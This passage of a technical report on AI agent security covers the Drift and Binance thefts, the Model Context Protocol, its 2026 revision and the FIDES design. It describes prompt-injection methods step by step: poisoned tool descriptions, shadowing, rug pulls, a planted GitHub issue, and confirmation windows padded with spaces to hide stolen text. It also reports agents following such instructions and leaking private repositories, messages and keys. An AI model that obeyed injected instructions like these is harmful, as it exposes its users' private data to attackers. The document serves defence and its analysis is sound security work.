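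Narrow scopes would have reduced the loss at each of the 700 organisations, though they would not have kept the Drift attackers out of any of them. An agent that talks to potential buyers plausibly needs access to account records and sales opportunities. It has a less obvious need to export support cases in bulk, and those were likely to contain keys to other systems. An hourly limit on the number of records retrieved would also have helped, since a chat agent looks up only a few at a time.

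For Binance, the relevant limits are on the AI tool and the signing service. In *Record 8.4 Trillion Won Unauthorised Withdrawal, Was AI Used?*, a column published the day before Binance's report, the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) recommends separating permission to read data from permission to change it, and permission to draft messages from permission to send them. A tool that could only read code might not have helped anyone take over a colleague's system, unless what it read included passwords. At the signing service, a cap on withdrawals per minute, enforced in code, would have limited the loss whatever had gone wrong earlier. The cap would have to be high enough for days when many customers withdraw at once, so it would have reduced the theft without preventing it.

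Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A bound token works only together with a secret key, and the program using it has to prove with each request that it has the key. (Binding a token to one MCP server is a different measure, which limits where the token is accepted.) Binding would have made the stolen Drift tokens useless on the attackers' own machines, unless Salesloft had stored the keys where the attackers could copy them too. If the keys had been in hardware that never releases them, the attackers would have had to send every request through Drift's own servers. Attackers who control those servers can still do this, but only until the company shuts them out.

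Binding would probably have helped Binance much less. The attackers worked from employees' computers, so their requests could have come from the right device with the right key. Binding would have helped only where they took a credential and used it on another device.

Revocation can be very fast once someone knows what to revoke. Having a central supplier helped here, because Salesloft and the platforms could cut off Drift for all customers at once. But they did so on August 20, two days after the last date in Google's initial account of the thefts, so the revocation may have prevented further copying without interrupting the main campaign. The compromise of the Drift Email tokens became known later. Each customer also had to find and replace any keys in the stolen records, which nobody could do centrally.

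In June, Binance responded in the standard way by removing the first infected computer and resetting the credentials, but revoking access could not undo what the attackers had learned about the engineer's colleagues. The best remaining chance to stop the theft was in the nine days after October 20. There was little time once the withdrawals began, though accounts differ on how much. Nam puts the theft at about twenty minutes, while Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports unauthorised withdrawals for nearly four hours. Both could be right if most of the money went early. Only an automatic cut-off is likely to help within twenty minutes, but a team on call could do a lot in four hours.

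Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026). Both companies changed parts of their architecture after the thefts without needing a new invention, and doing the same work beforehand would have been cheaper.

### How much of the harm is specific to AI

Very little of the Drift theft depended on AI. The attackers broke into a code repository and a cloud environment, took tokens and exported records. They could have done the same if Drift had been a survey form with the same tokens. AI is relevant mainly because an agent becomes more useful with each system it can reach, which gives companies a reason to grant it more tokens, with broader access, than they would give a survey form.

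Ori Segal, a security executive, takes a similar view of the Binance theft. He argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI. Binance's chronology mostly supports this. Tampered downloads, fake recruiters and stolen credentials are old methods. The FBI blames the same group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

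The attackers may have used AI in the other steps, even though those steps didn't require it. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI makes hacking "so much easier", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reports, but in that remark he didn't identify a step that AI made easier in this case. Lee thought the attackers likely had AI hacking tools, largely because Binance is such a hard target, but that is weak evidence. Lee's better example is a case Google published in September 2026, in which an attacker inside a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a large credential theft in under six hours. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, however, counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets in the laundering of the Binance money, and its co-founder Tom Robinson told followers that this was probably conventional automation with human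 oversight and not an AI agent, according to Greig.

Segal's point about the tool itself is harder to assess because it depends on whether the attackers could have reached the two developers' systems without it. Lee recommends that companies record what their AI tools read, which functions they run and who approved important actions. Such a log, kept where the attackers could not delete it, would show whether Binance's tool gave them new access or only saved them effort.

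## The Model Context Protocol: how a shared connector standard spreads context

Drift's Salesforce connector linked one application to one service. Connecting each of M applications to each of N services this way may take as many as M × N connectors. With a common standard, each application and each service needs only one implementation, so the total falls to M + N. For 10 applications and 50 services, that is 60 implementations instead of up to 500 connectors.

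Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a shared connector standard. MCP makes it easy to connect an agent to a new service, and also to bring text from many unrelated parties into one context.

### Hosts, clients and servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles in the protocol. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The server is a separate program that offers tools or data. The client is a component inside the host that connects to a server.

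A local server runs on the user's computer. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client reaches it over the web, so it needs the same protection as any other web service.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) breaks a tool call into seven steps. Suppose a user has connected a calendar server and asks when they are free on Friday. The server has already sent the host a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The host sends the question to the model, which can also see this list. The model chooses a tool for listing events and fills in Friday's date. The client passes the request to the server, which looks up the events and returns them. The model turns the result into an answer, which the host displays.

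Whoever builds an MCP server writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. When a company builds a connector for its own application, its developers usually write these descriptions, but with MCP a stranger may write them. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that an agent reads tool descriptions as trusted context before it decides what to send to a tool.

### One context for every server

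In Zhao and colleagues' account, each client connects to a single server, so the servers have no direct contact with one another. They are still not isolated, because their tool descriptions and results all go to the same model. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description.

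In Invariant's first test, the description of a tool for adding two numbers included instructions to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents in an extra field called "sidenote". One file typically holds credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and the other was a private key for logging in to remote machines. Cursor's agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not show the full input.

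The second test used two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one that offered only the addition tool. This time the tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to an address the attacker controlled. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, the agent sent the message to that address instead. Invariant calls this "shadowing". The attacker's tool doesn't have to run, because its description is enough to change how the agent uses the other server's tool. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a subtler version, in which the description makes the model wait for a common phrase such as "thank you" and then forward the whole conversation.

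With a common connector standard, developers write one connector for each application and one for each service, instead of one for every pairing of the two. But the number of possible interactions inside one agent still grows roughly with the square of the number of connected servers. With ten servers, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs in which text from one server could change how the agent uses another, though many of these pairs will be harmless.

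Attacks can work this way even if no server is malicious. Zhao and colleagues planted instructions in outside content and built ten chains of tools, each with one tool to read the content, one to fetch private data and one to send it out. Nine of the chains combined tools from different servers. The attack succeeded in 36 of 100 attempts, with individual chains succeeding between zero and eight times out of ten. Because the results varied this much and the models dated from 2025, the average is a poor guide to any particular agent today.

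The accompanying survey, which may be useful for longer, found that 370 of 1,360 servers had at least one tool that could serve in such a chain, but only two had tools for all three steps. Nearly every server would therefore look unable to leak data by itself. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), an automated analysis of 10,121 servers, concludes that reviewers need to examine chains of tools. In one of its cases, one tool wrote a file and another executed it, and together they bypassed a restriction. The researchers tested a sample of 150 reported problems in a sandbox and reproduced 124, so most of the sampled reports described real problems.

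### The WhatsApp server and the description that changed

Six days after its first report, Invariant Labs published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which describes an attack that used shadowing to steal private messages. The user's agent was connected to a genuine server that let it read and send WhatsApp messages, and to the attacker's server, which offered a "fact of the day".

The first time the attacker's server ran, it described its tool in one harmless line, and the user approved it. On the second launch, it supplied a new description containing instructions for the model to send every WhatsApp message to a particular phone number, supposedly a proxy, and to include a list of recent messages so the proxy could verify the user's identity. The host did not notify the user of the change. Invariant calls this kind of switch a "rug pull".

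The fact-of-the-day tool never had to run, so sandboxing the attacker's program would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, since the agent had the user's own access to the messages. The host asked for confirmation before sending, but the window showed an unfamiliar phone number and a message that seemed to say only "Hi", because a long run of spaces had pushed the stolen text out of sight to the right.

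Invariant reports that the attack could take the user's entire chat history, but it could take only what was already in the agent's context. The malicious description contained an instruction to take the results of an earlier request to list chats, so a user who had not made that request would have lost much less.

Invariant recommends pinning as one defence. The host stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved tool description and refuses to use the tool if the hash changes. This deterministic control would have caught the switch, but not the poisoned addition tool, whose description was already malicious when the user first approved it.

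Pinning also would not have stopped Invariant's second WhatsApp attack, which needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a message, the agent read it while listing chats, and the attack extracted the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack harder because they had to make the message look like the end of a data record. They also suspect that models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

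### From a private repository to a public one

In a third demonstration, all the data passed through one non-malicious server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used GitHub's official MCP server with an account that had a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository. The researchers filed one in which they praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and told the reader to go through the introductory files of all the author's repositories and write a new chapter (quoted in Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*).

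The user asked the agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the project's open issues. The agent found the planted issue, read the private repositories and put information from them into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The pull request named private projects and revealed the user's salary and plans to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

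Invariant argues that GitHub could not fix this by patching its server, because the server's code had no flaw. The user had authorised the agent to make each call. An access token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent from reaching private data, but many developers want help with both public and private repositories. Invariant instead proposes a rule in code that limits an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also block tasks that span repositories, such as updating an application after changing a library it uses.

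GitHub (2025) later added a scan for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scan would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move abroad that leaked in the demonstration, because they lack the recognisable format that such secrets often have.

### The NSA's eight concerns

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that lists eight concerns about the protocol. They are easier to act on when sorted by whether the problem lies mainly in the protocol, in the software that implements it, or in how organisations run that software.

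Three of these problems lie mainly in the protocol. On access control, MCP does not define how to link a session to an identity, and components have no standard way to exchange permissions based on a user's role. On tokens and sessions, the specification does not require tokens to expire or say how to revoke them, so a stolen token may keep working. On approval, once a user has accepted a server, it can often change what it does without asking again, as in the WhatsApp attack. The NSA cites the November 2025 version of MCP, but the 2026 revision adds to the authorisation rules.

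Two concerns come mainly from how the protocol is implemented. The first is serialisation, the conversion of structured data into a form that programs can send to each other. If the receiving program does not check the data strictly, an attacker may be able to insert code or instructions for the model. The second is inconsistent behaviour between implementations. For example, one travel assistant might connect a request to an old email about holiday plans, while another treats the request as new. An attacker who can influence the earlier context may be able to steer the result.

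The remaining three arise mainly during operation. Someone may set up a harmless weather server and later use it for sensitive location data without adding restrictions. Many deployments keep poor audit logs or none. Attackers can exhaust a server with floods of requests or with legitimate but very complex tasks.

The categories overlap because the protocol leaves many protections optional. For example, running a server without a login is an operational mistake, but MCP permits it.

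The NSA recommends running tools in sandboxes, separating tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, and sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy. Separating the tools keeps public and sensitive data out of the same context, but it rules out tasks that need both. The proxy would probably not have stopped either of Invariant's leaks, because the data left through WhatsApp and GitHub, which the user had chosen to connect. In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, data also left through approved domains.

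### How many servers are exposed

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counts MCP services that anyone can reach. The company, which scans the internet, connected to each candidate, completed MCP's opening exchange and requested a list of what the service offered, but ran no tools. By April 28, 2026, it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses. Of these, 687 advertised control over the underlying system, and about 90 offered tools with names such as "run_command".

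A tool's name does not prove that it works, and some of these services are probably tests. Censys suspects that one server, which seemed to publish a company's production credentials, was a decoy. The count passed 21,000 by May 6, but Censys began collecting this data only on April 24, so the increase may largely reflect better coverage. An earlier count by the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers without authorisation controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). The two companies counted differently, so their figures do not give a growth rate.

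Nearly 90% of the services Censys found reported the March 2025 version of MCP. Two newer versions had been released by November 2025, although Censys calls the March version the latest, and fewer than 2% of services reported either of them. This suggests that new security rules reach working servers slowly. However, a server normally replies with the version a client proposes if the server supports it, so the result may partly reflect the version Censys's scanner proposed.

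Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the servers without authentication that they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 real customer records. They also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

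Padilla actively tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. In that study, 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, not 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. The remaining gap could come from the samples, since servers that a stranger can test are likely to be less protected.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry, a public directory, instead of testing live services. The scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 11.1% of them, but many of the 294 findings checked manually were false alarms, and Kraishan's corrected estimate is about 7.6%. Most of these were servers open to the network without proper protection.

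The scan found no poisoned tool descriptions. This is statistically compatible with at most about four such servers in the whole set, although the scanner could not recognise well-disguised instructions. Such poisoning, the attack used in the best-known demonstrations, therefore seems rare in the official registry, while ordinary carelessness is common.

Kraishan's findings on changes are less reassuring. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine. But the registry keeps no record of tool descriptions, so it would not show a rug pull like the WhatsApp one. Frequent harmless changes would also make pinning harder to use. If MCP hosts warned about every change, users would see many false alarms and might start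 approving changes without reading the warnings.

### The dispute over starting local servers

The largest figure in the public debate concerns local servers. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* claims that a flaw in MCP's official software libraries leaves up to 200,000 instances open to takeover. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports that Anthropic replied that the behaviour is "expected".

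To start a local server, the libraries run a command from the host's configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the libraries do not first check that the command starts an MCP server. If the command deletes files, the library deletes them and then returns an error because no server has started.

This adds little risk when the computer's owner writes the configuration, since the owner can already run any command. It becomes dangerous when an outsider can influence the configuration, and OX found several products where this was possible. LangFlow, a program for building AI workflows, let people add server configurations without logging in, and OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet. In the code editor Windsurf, the agent could edit the configuration file, so instructions hidden in web content could make it add a malicious entry, which ran immediately.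 OX also ran commands on six live platforms.

According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the only word Anthropic has put on record is "expected". OX says Anthropic's position is that this is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking input. A summary of the Model Context Protocol project's security policy similarly states that a malicious local server can already run code because someone has started it, and that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". The security firm Cantina notes that the project's guidance treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that calls for explicit consent and sandboxing.

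Anthropic can reasonably argue that starting programs is not a flaw in a function designed to do so. The figure of 200,000 is weak because OX counts only about 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and a copy of the library is exposed only if the application around it lets an outsider choose the command. OX has better evidence for the narrower claim that the design makes a serious mistake easy, since many separate teams made it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults implies that the system should refuse a command when a developer forgets a check, but here the command runs.

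OX proposed requiring developers either to define the allowed commands in advance or to switch on a setting with "unsafe" in its name before the library accepts arbitrary ones. A change in the official libraries would protect the projects that depend on them only once those projects update, not instantly, as OX claims. A list of allowed commands can also fail. The AI platform Flowise permitted only certain programs, but in its tests OX used an option in one of them to run a different command. A safe list would have to specify the whole command, including its options, which would make it harder for users to add new servers. The "unsafe" setting would take little work to add and would make the risk visible, but a developer could still switch it on and make the same mistake.

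OX also reports that nine of the 11 MCP registries it tested accepted a malicious trial upload. If this is typical, the absence of obvious poisoning in Kraishan's scan is probably due more to a lack of attempts than to careful vetting.

### What a common format gives defenders

Interoperability also helps defenders. A company with 500 separate connectors might need to write monitoring code for each. With MCP, every tool call has the same basic form, a tool name and a set of named inputs, so a single proxy between hosts and servers can record calls, block some of them and compare tool descriptions with approved copies. Invariant's one-repository rule takes only a few lines of code, and its scanner can run as such a proxy without changes to the agent.

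The common format also makes forgotten servers easier to find. The NSA advises organisations to scan their own networks for open or unauthorised MCP servers. Attackers can run the same scans, as Censys's count shows, so the common format mainly helps organisations that scan before attackers do.

The NSA warns that proxies designed for MCP are still limited and immature. Even better proxies would face a more basic problem because a tool call does not show where its contents came from. In the WhatsApp attack, a proxy would have handled a message going to a phone number. It could have searched earlier traffic and found that number in the fact-of-the-day description, but an attacker could evade that search by telling the model to assemble the number from pieces. A proxy also cannot inspect anything that does not travel through MCP, such as the image request in EchoLeak or a command run by an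 agent's built-in tools. And because private data from every connected service would pass through the proxy, it would be a valuable target, as Drift's token store was.

A host can limit the shared context more directly by connecting only the servers a task needs. If the fact-of-the-day server is not connected while the agent handles WhatsApp messages, its description cannot affect them. As with least privilege generally, it is hard to know in advance which servers a task will need.

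## The 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol: adding security to a standard in use

Developers were already running MCP servers when the protocol got its first authorization rules. Its maintainers have been adding security ever since, so its history is a good test of how much late additions can improve a standard's security.

### Five versions in 21 months

The first specification of the Model Context Protocol (2024) left out authentication (establishing who is calling) and authorisation (deciding what the caller may do), though clients and servers could agree on their own methods. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, that the original design was for one desktop application talking to a server on the same computer. A local server usually runs with the user's own access, so a login would have added little.

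Remote servers made that gap serious. The March 2025 version of the protocol introduced a more flexible way to reach servers over the web and an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June version classified MCP servers as "resource servers", which accept tokens that an authorisation server issues (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). It also required clients to name the server they want a token for. The November version let clients wait to ask for extra permissions until a task needs them.

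The July 28, 2026 version is the largest revision so far. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), this version adds a check on who issued an authorisation response, ties a client's stored credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, and removes sessions.

Authorisation is still optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends that web-based servers with authorisation follow its rules, and says local servers should take credentials from their environment instead. *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai, overstates the change when it describes the revision as a forced move to strict OAuth 2.1. The authorisation framework has used OAuth 2.1 since March 2025, and a server with no login still conforms.

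### Tokens that work at only one server

Suppose an employee connects an agent to the company's file server and to a weather server run by a stranger. When a client contacts a protected MCP server without a token, the server directs it to a document naming the authorisation server to use. The stranger's document names the company's authorisation server. The client sends the employee there to log in, the employee approves, and the client sends the resulting token to the weather server. If the file server accepts any token from the company's authorisation server, the stranger can use this one to read the company's files.

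The June 2025 rules address this by giving each token an audience, the one server it is for. The client includes the weather server's address when it requests a token, and the authorisation server records that address as the audience. The file server must refuse the token because its audience is the weather server.

This works only if the client, the authorisation server and the file server all implement it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that some authorisation servers don't support it. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reported in September that developers still widely omit both the client's statement and the server's check, 15 months after both became mandatory.

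A related rule forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token on to another service. The server must obtain a separate token for that service. This limits theft and keeps records accurate. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that forwarded tokens can make requests appear in the other service's logs under the wrong identity.

MCP still uses bearer tokens, so a thief who copies the file server's token can use it on that server, as the Drift attackers did with stolen tokens at Salesforce. The 2026 text recommends short-lived access tokens and requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for programs that cannot keep a secret, such as desktop applications.

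### Checking who issued a response

An OAuth login normally has two stages. The authorisation server first sends the user's browser back to the client with a short-lived code. The client then sends that code to the authorisation server and receives a token. A client that uses one authorisation server has only one place to send the code, but an MCP client may use dozens of these servers.

The stranger could also run an authorisation server and use it for a mix-up attack. When the employee starts logging in to the weather service, the stranger's server redirects the browser to the company's login page, which the employee trusts. The company's authorisation server issues a code, and the browser takes it back to the client. The client is still treating this as a login to the weather service, so it sends the code to the stranger, who exchanges it for a token to the company's files.

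Audiences do not prevent it, because the stranger writes the request that reaches the company's login page and can name the file server as the audience in that request. PKCE, an OAuth safeguard in which the client proves that it started the login, does not prevent it either, because the client sends the stranger its proof along with the code.

The 2026 version adopts a check from RFC 9207, an IETF standard. The authorisation server adds its own address to the response in a field called "iss", short for issuer. The client compares this address with the issuer it has already recorded. In the example, the client has recorded the stranger's address but receives the company's, so it must stop before sending the code anywhere.

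The remaining weakness is that authorisation servers only "should" include the field. If it is missing, the client rejects the response only when the authorisation server it expected has advertised support for the field. In a mix-up, that server belongs to the attacker, who can leave out the advertisement, so the attack still works if the company's server omits the field. If the company's server includes it, the client must compare the addresses, and the attacker cannot prevent this check by changing what their own server advertises.

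Ten weeks of testing followed the release candidate of May 21, 2026, but the final text did not tighten this rule. The candidate's announcement said the check mattered especially for MCP because one client deals with many servers, and called for authorisation servers to start sending the field. Under the final specification, a later version is expected to make the field mandatory. Waiting avoids breaking logins at companies whose authorisation servers don't send the field yet, but leaves those companies exposed.

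### A tool call before and after

Under the November 2025 version, a client had to complete an opening handshake before it could call a tool. The server could then issue a session ID, although Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that this was the server's choice. If it did, a later request to look up Friday's calendar looked roughly like this:

```
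POST /mcp
Mcp-Session-Id: 5d81-c07e

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "list_events",
            "arguments": {"day": "2026-08-07"}}}
```

In the July 2026 version, the client can send the same request without a handshake:

```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: list_events
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "list_events",
            "arguments": {"day": "2026-08-07"},
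            "_meta": { client name, version, capabilities }}}
```

If the calendar server requires a login, both requests also carry an access token.

The main reason for the change was scale. A busy service runs many copies of its server, and a session tied each client to the copy that had issued the session ID, unless all the copies shared a store of sessions. The protocol is now stateless, meaning that a server can process each request without stored information from earlier ones, so any copy can answer it.

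Two attacks became harder as a side effect. The protocol no longer has sessions, so an attacker can't take one over by stealing its ID. A server also can't interrupt the user with an unexpected prompt, because it can send prompts only in reply to a client's request.

The new headers name the tool a request calls, so a company's gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the message. But an attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body, so servers must reject requests in which the two names differ. Zavodchik and colleagues also warn about an option that copies tool inputs into headers, since a developer who uses it for a password or key exposes that secret to every proxy and log along the way.

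Few servers depended on sessions. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. The survey found no reference to the session ID in the application code of 90% of the servers, and another 6.3% had only standard setup code. A language model classified the servers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they support the decision to remove sessions without a transition period.

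### State moves into the conversation

A server may still need to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. In the new design, the server creates an identifier, called a handle, and returns it in a tool result. A tool that creates a basket might return "bsk_41c9", and the model includes that text whenever it adds an item or checks out. The protocol has no special type for handles, so the client receives them as ordinary text.

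Alexander argues that sessions were never a reliable place to keep a basket, because the specification did not define when a session begins or ends. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, which would have emptied the basket each time. Most desktop applications kept one session open until they closed, so separate conversations could share a basket.

Everything in a session also had to have the same scope. In Alexander's example, several agents researching products for a single order need one shared basket but separate browsers. If they share a session, they interfere with one another's browsing, but separate sessions give them separate baskets. With handles, the coordinating agent can give them all the same basket handle while each opens its own browser.

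In the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) says that handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see them and pass them between tools. The announcement gives no measurements, but the pattern is familiar from GitHub's MCP server, which already uses pull request numbers this way, and Stripe's, which uses customer IDs. Alexander concedes that a model may copy a handle wrongly, or lose it when the host condenses a long conversation, but says current models carry such identifiers reliably.

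### Who may use a handle

Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, objects that visibility also helps attackers. The model never saw a session ID, so it could not reveal one. A handle appears in the conversation, where injected instructions can make the model disclose it, and people may paste it into a support ticket or chat. An attacker can also plant a handle by hiding text that tells the model to continue with a task the attacker controls. Kale (2026) makes the same argument in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*.

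The maintainers answer that a handle should identify something without granting access to it. Many people may see the address of a Google document, but Google still checks who is asking before it opens the file. *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends that servers store each handle with the user's ID from the verified token and refuse the handle from anyone else.

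This check covers both of Pik's cases when the attacker and the victim have separate accounts. A stranger who copies the employee's basket handle cannot open the basket. If the stranger plants a handle from their own account, the server rejects it because the request carries the employee's token. Kale's headline is therefore true only of servers that skip the check or cannot perform it.

Pik's comparison also makes the old design look safer than it was. It describes session IDs as bound to the user, but Alexander points to an official Python library that accepted a session ID without checking that the same user had created it. Servers always needed this check, but handles make it easier to exploit a server that lacks it.

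Many of the servers Zhou and colleagues counted cannot perform the check because they have no logins, so anyone who has the handle has access. Alexander recommends long random handles that expire. These stop an attacker from guessing a handle but not from reading one in a conversation.

The check also doesn't prevent misuse of a user's own handles. Suppose the employee has one workspace for private notes and another that a client can read. Injected text could make the model copy the notes into the workspace the client can read. Both handles belong to the employee, so the server would accept each call, and the agent would again be a confused deputy.

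Server developers need to take similar care with unfinished requests. If a server needs confirmation before deleting three files, it now returns the question with a block of saved state, and the client repeats the request with both the user's answer and the block. In the May announcement's example, the block is only encoded, so anyone can decode it into a step number and three file names. A server that accepted the returned block without verifying it could delete files the user never approved. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification includes a warning to developers to verify this state but does not prescribe a method.

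### Web pages inside the conversation

The revision also includes MCP Apps, an official extension that lets a server supply an interactive web page for the host to display in the conversation. A travel server could show a seat map, for example, instead of describing the free seats in text. The host displays the page in a sandboxed frame, isolated from the rest of the application. Clicks on the page become MCP requests, so the host can log them and ask for consent as it does for other tool calls. The extension is optional for both hosts and servers.

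The sandbox does not make the page's contents trustworthy. Zavodchik and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a tool to save a malicious script in a record. When another user opens that record in an MCP App, the script runs, and it can display a fake prompt or send the data in the panel to the attacker. Pik adds that a page could imitate a code editor's own login window. Even a sandbox working as designed would not stop the user from entering a password there.

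EchoLeak also took data out while a browser displayed an answer. A host that adopts MCP Apps has to restrict the addresses a panel may contact, or it gives attackers another way to take data out during display.

### Old features and slow upgrades

The maintainers removed sessions from the new version immediately, but they also adopted a rule that other features must keep working for at least twelve months after being marked as deprecated. The features they marked in July 2026 can therefore be removed on July 28, 2027, at the earliest.

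One of these is Roots, which a client uses to tell a server which folders to work in. Roots still works, although Pik says it no longer exists. A list of folders can't by itself restrain a program that has wider access, so Roots is not the enforcement point for file access that Pik describes. Pik's example, an agent that opened 340 unrelated files, dates from before the change.

Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an unknown client register itself with an authorisation server, is a more important case for security. The May announcement did not list it among the deprecated features, but Jaiswal's guide did by July 21, and so does the final version. *Security Best Practices* describes how it can contribute to an attack on an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service under one shared identity:

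1. The user approves the shared identity once, and the outside service remembers this with a browser cookie.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, giving their own web address for replies, and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks, and the outside service recognises the cookie and skips its consent page.
4. The MCP server sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for access to the user's account.

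The specification requires the MCP server itself to ask the user to approve each new client, which can prevent this. The replacement for Dynamic Client Registration identifies a client by a web address where the client publishes its details. This lets the authorisation server judge a client by its domain, but an attacker can own a domain too, so the server still needs the user's consent for each client.

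The release announcement says that all four of the best-supported official libraries worked with the new version on the first day, and that together they have nearly half a billion downloads a month. Kale takes this early support as evidence that the new risks are already present in production systems. Some of them probably are, but a download count does not show which version a server runs. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support was still rolling out across Claude products.

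Servers were slow to adopt earlier versions. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (January 2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one. Censys's April 2026 scan also suggested slow upgrades.

The two designs are also incompatible. Hashnode's *MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions* (2026) points out that a client that supports only one version can't talk to a server that supports only the other. A client must support both versions to reach both kinds of server. When it connects to an old server, it follows the old rules, including session IDs, so an organisation that upgrades its clients still depends on others to upgrade their servers.

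### The same attacks under the new rules

The GitHub attack from Invariant Labs would work just as well under the 2026 version. The agent's token would come from the correct issuer and be valid only for GitHub's server, and every request would carry the user's identity. Each check would pass, but the instructions planted in the GitHub issue could still steer the agent.

Tool poisoning also remains possible. The changelog contains no rule requiring hosts to ask for approval again when a tool's description changes, which was one of the NSA's concerns in May. Pinning should become slightly easier, because a server's tool list is no longer allowed to vary between connections or change as a side effect of another call. A malicious server can ignore these rules, but a host that compares descriptions should see fewer harmless differences.

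The maintainers could add protection for identity and routing because ordinary code can compare a token's audience, an issuer's address or a tool's name with its correct value. These late additions closed real security holes, although they took several versions and protect only those who adopt them. However, no field in a request shows whether a sentence in a bug report should influence the agent's next action. After MCP delivers that sentence, the host mixes it with everything else, so a remedy has to work inside the agent and track where text came from.

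## FIDES: an agent built to track where its data came from

FIDES is an agent design from Microsoft researchers that uses information-flow control, in which ordinary code checks labels on the data before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and measures how many tasks an agent can still complete under it.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace information-flow control to the 1970s, when Bell and LaPadula wrote the rule that secret data must not flow to anyone without permission to read it. Biba added a matching rule that unreliable data must not influence anything that needs reliable data.

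### Labels and how they combine

A FIDES label has a secrecy part and an integrity part. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. The labels have an order, written ⊑, that runs from less to more restrictive:

public ⊑ secret  
trusted ⊑ untrusted

When an agent derives something from two inputs, the result gets the join (written ⊔) of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A summary of one public and one secret document is therefore labeled secret, and a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is labeled untrusted.

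Companies usually need finer distinctions than public and secret, so the secrecy part can instead list the people who may read the data. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read another. If an agent combines the two, the result may go only to people who could already read both:

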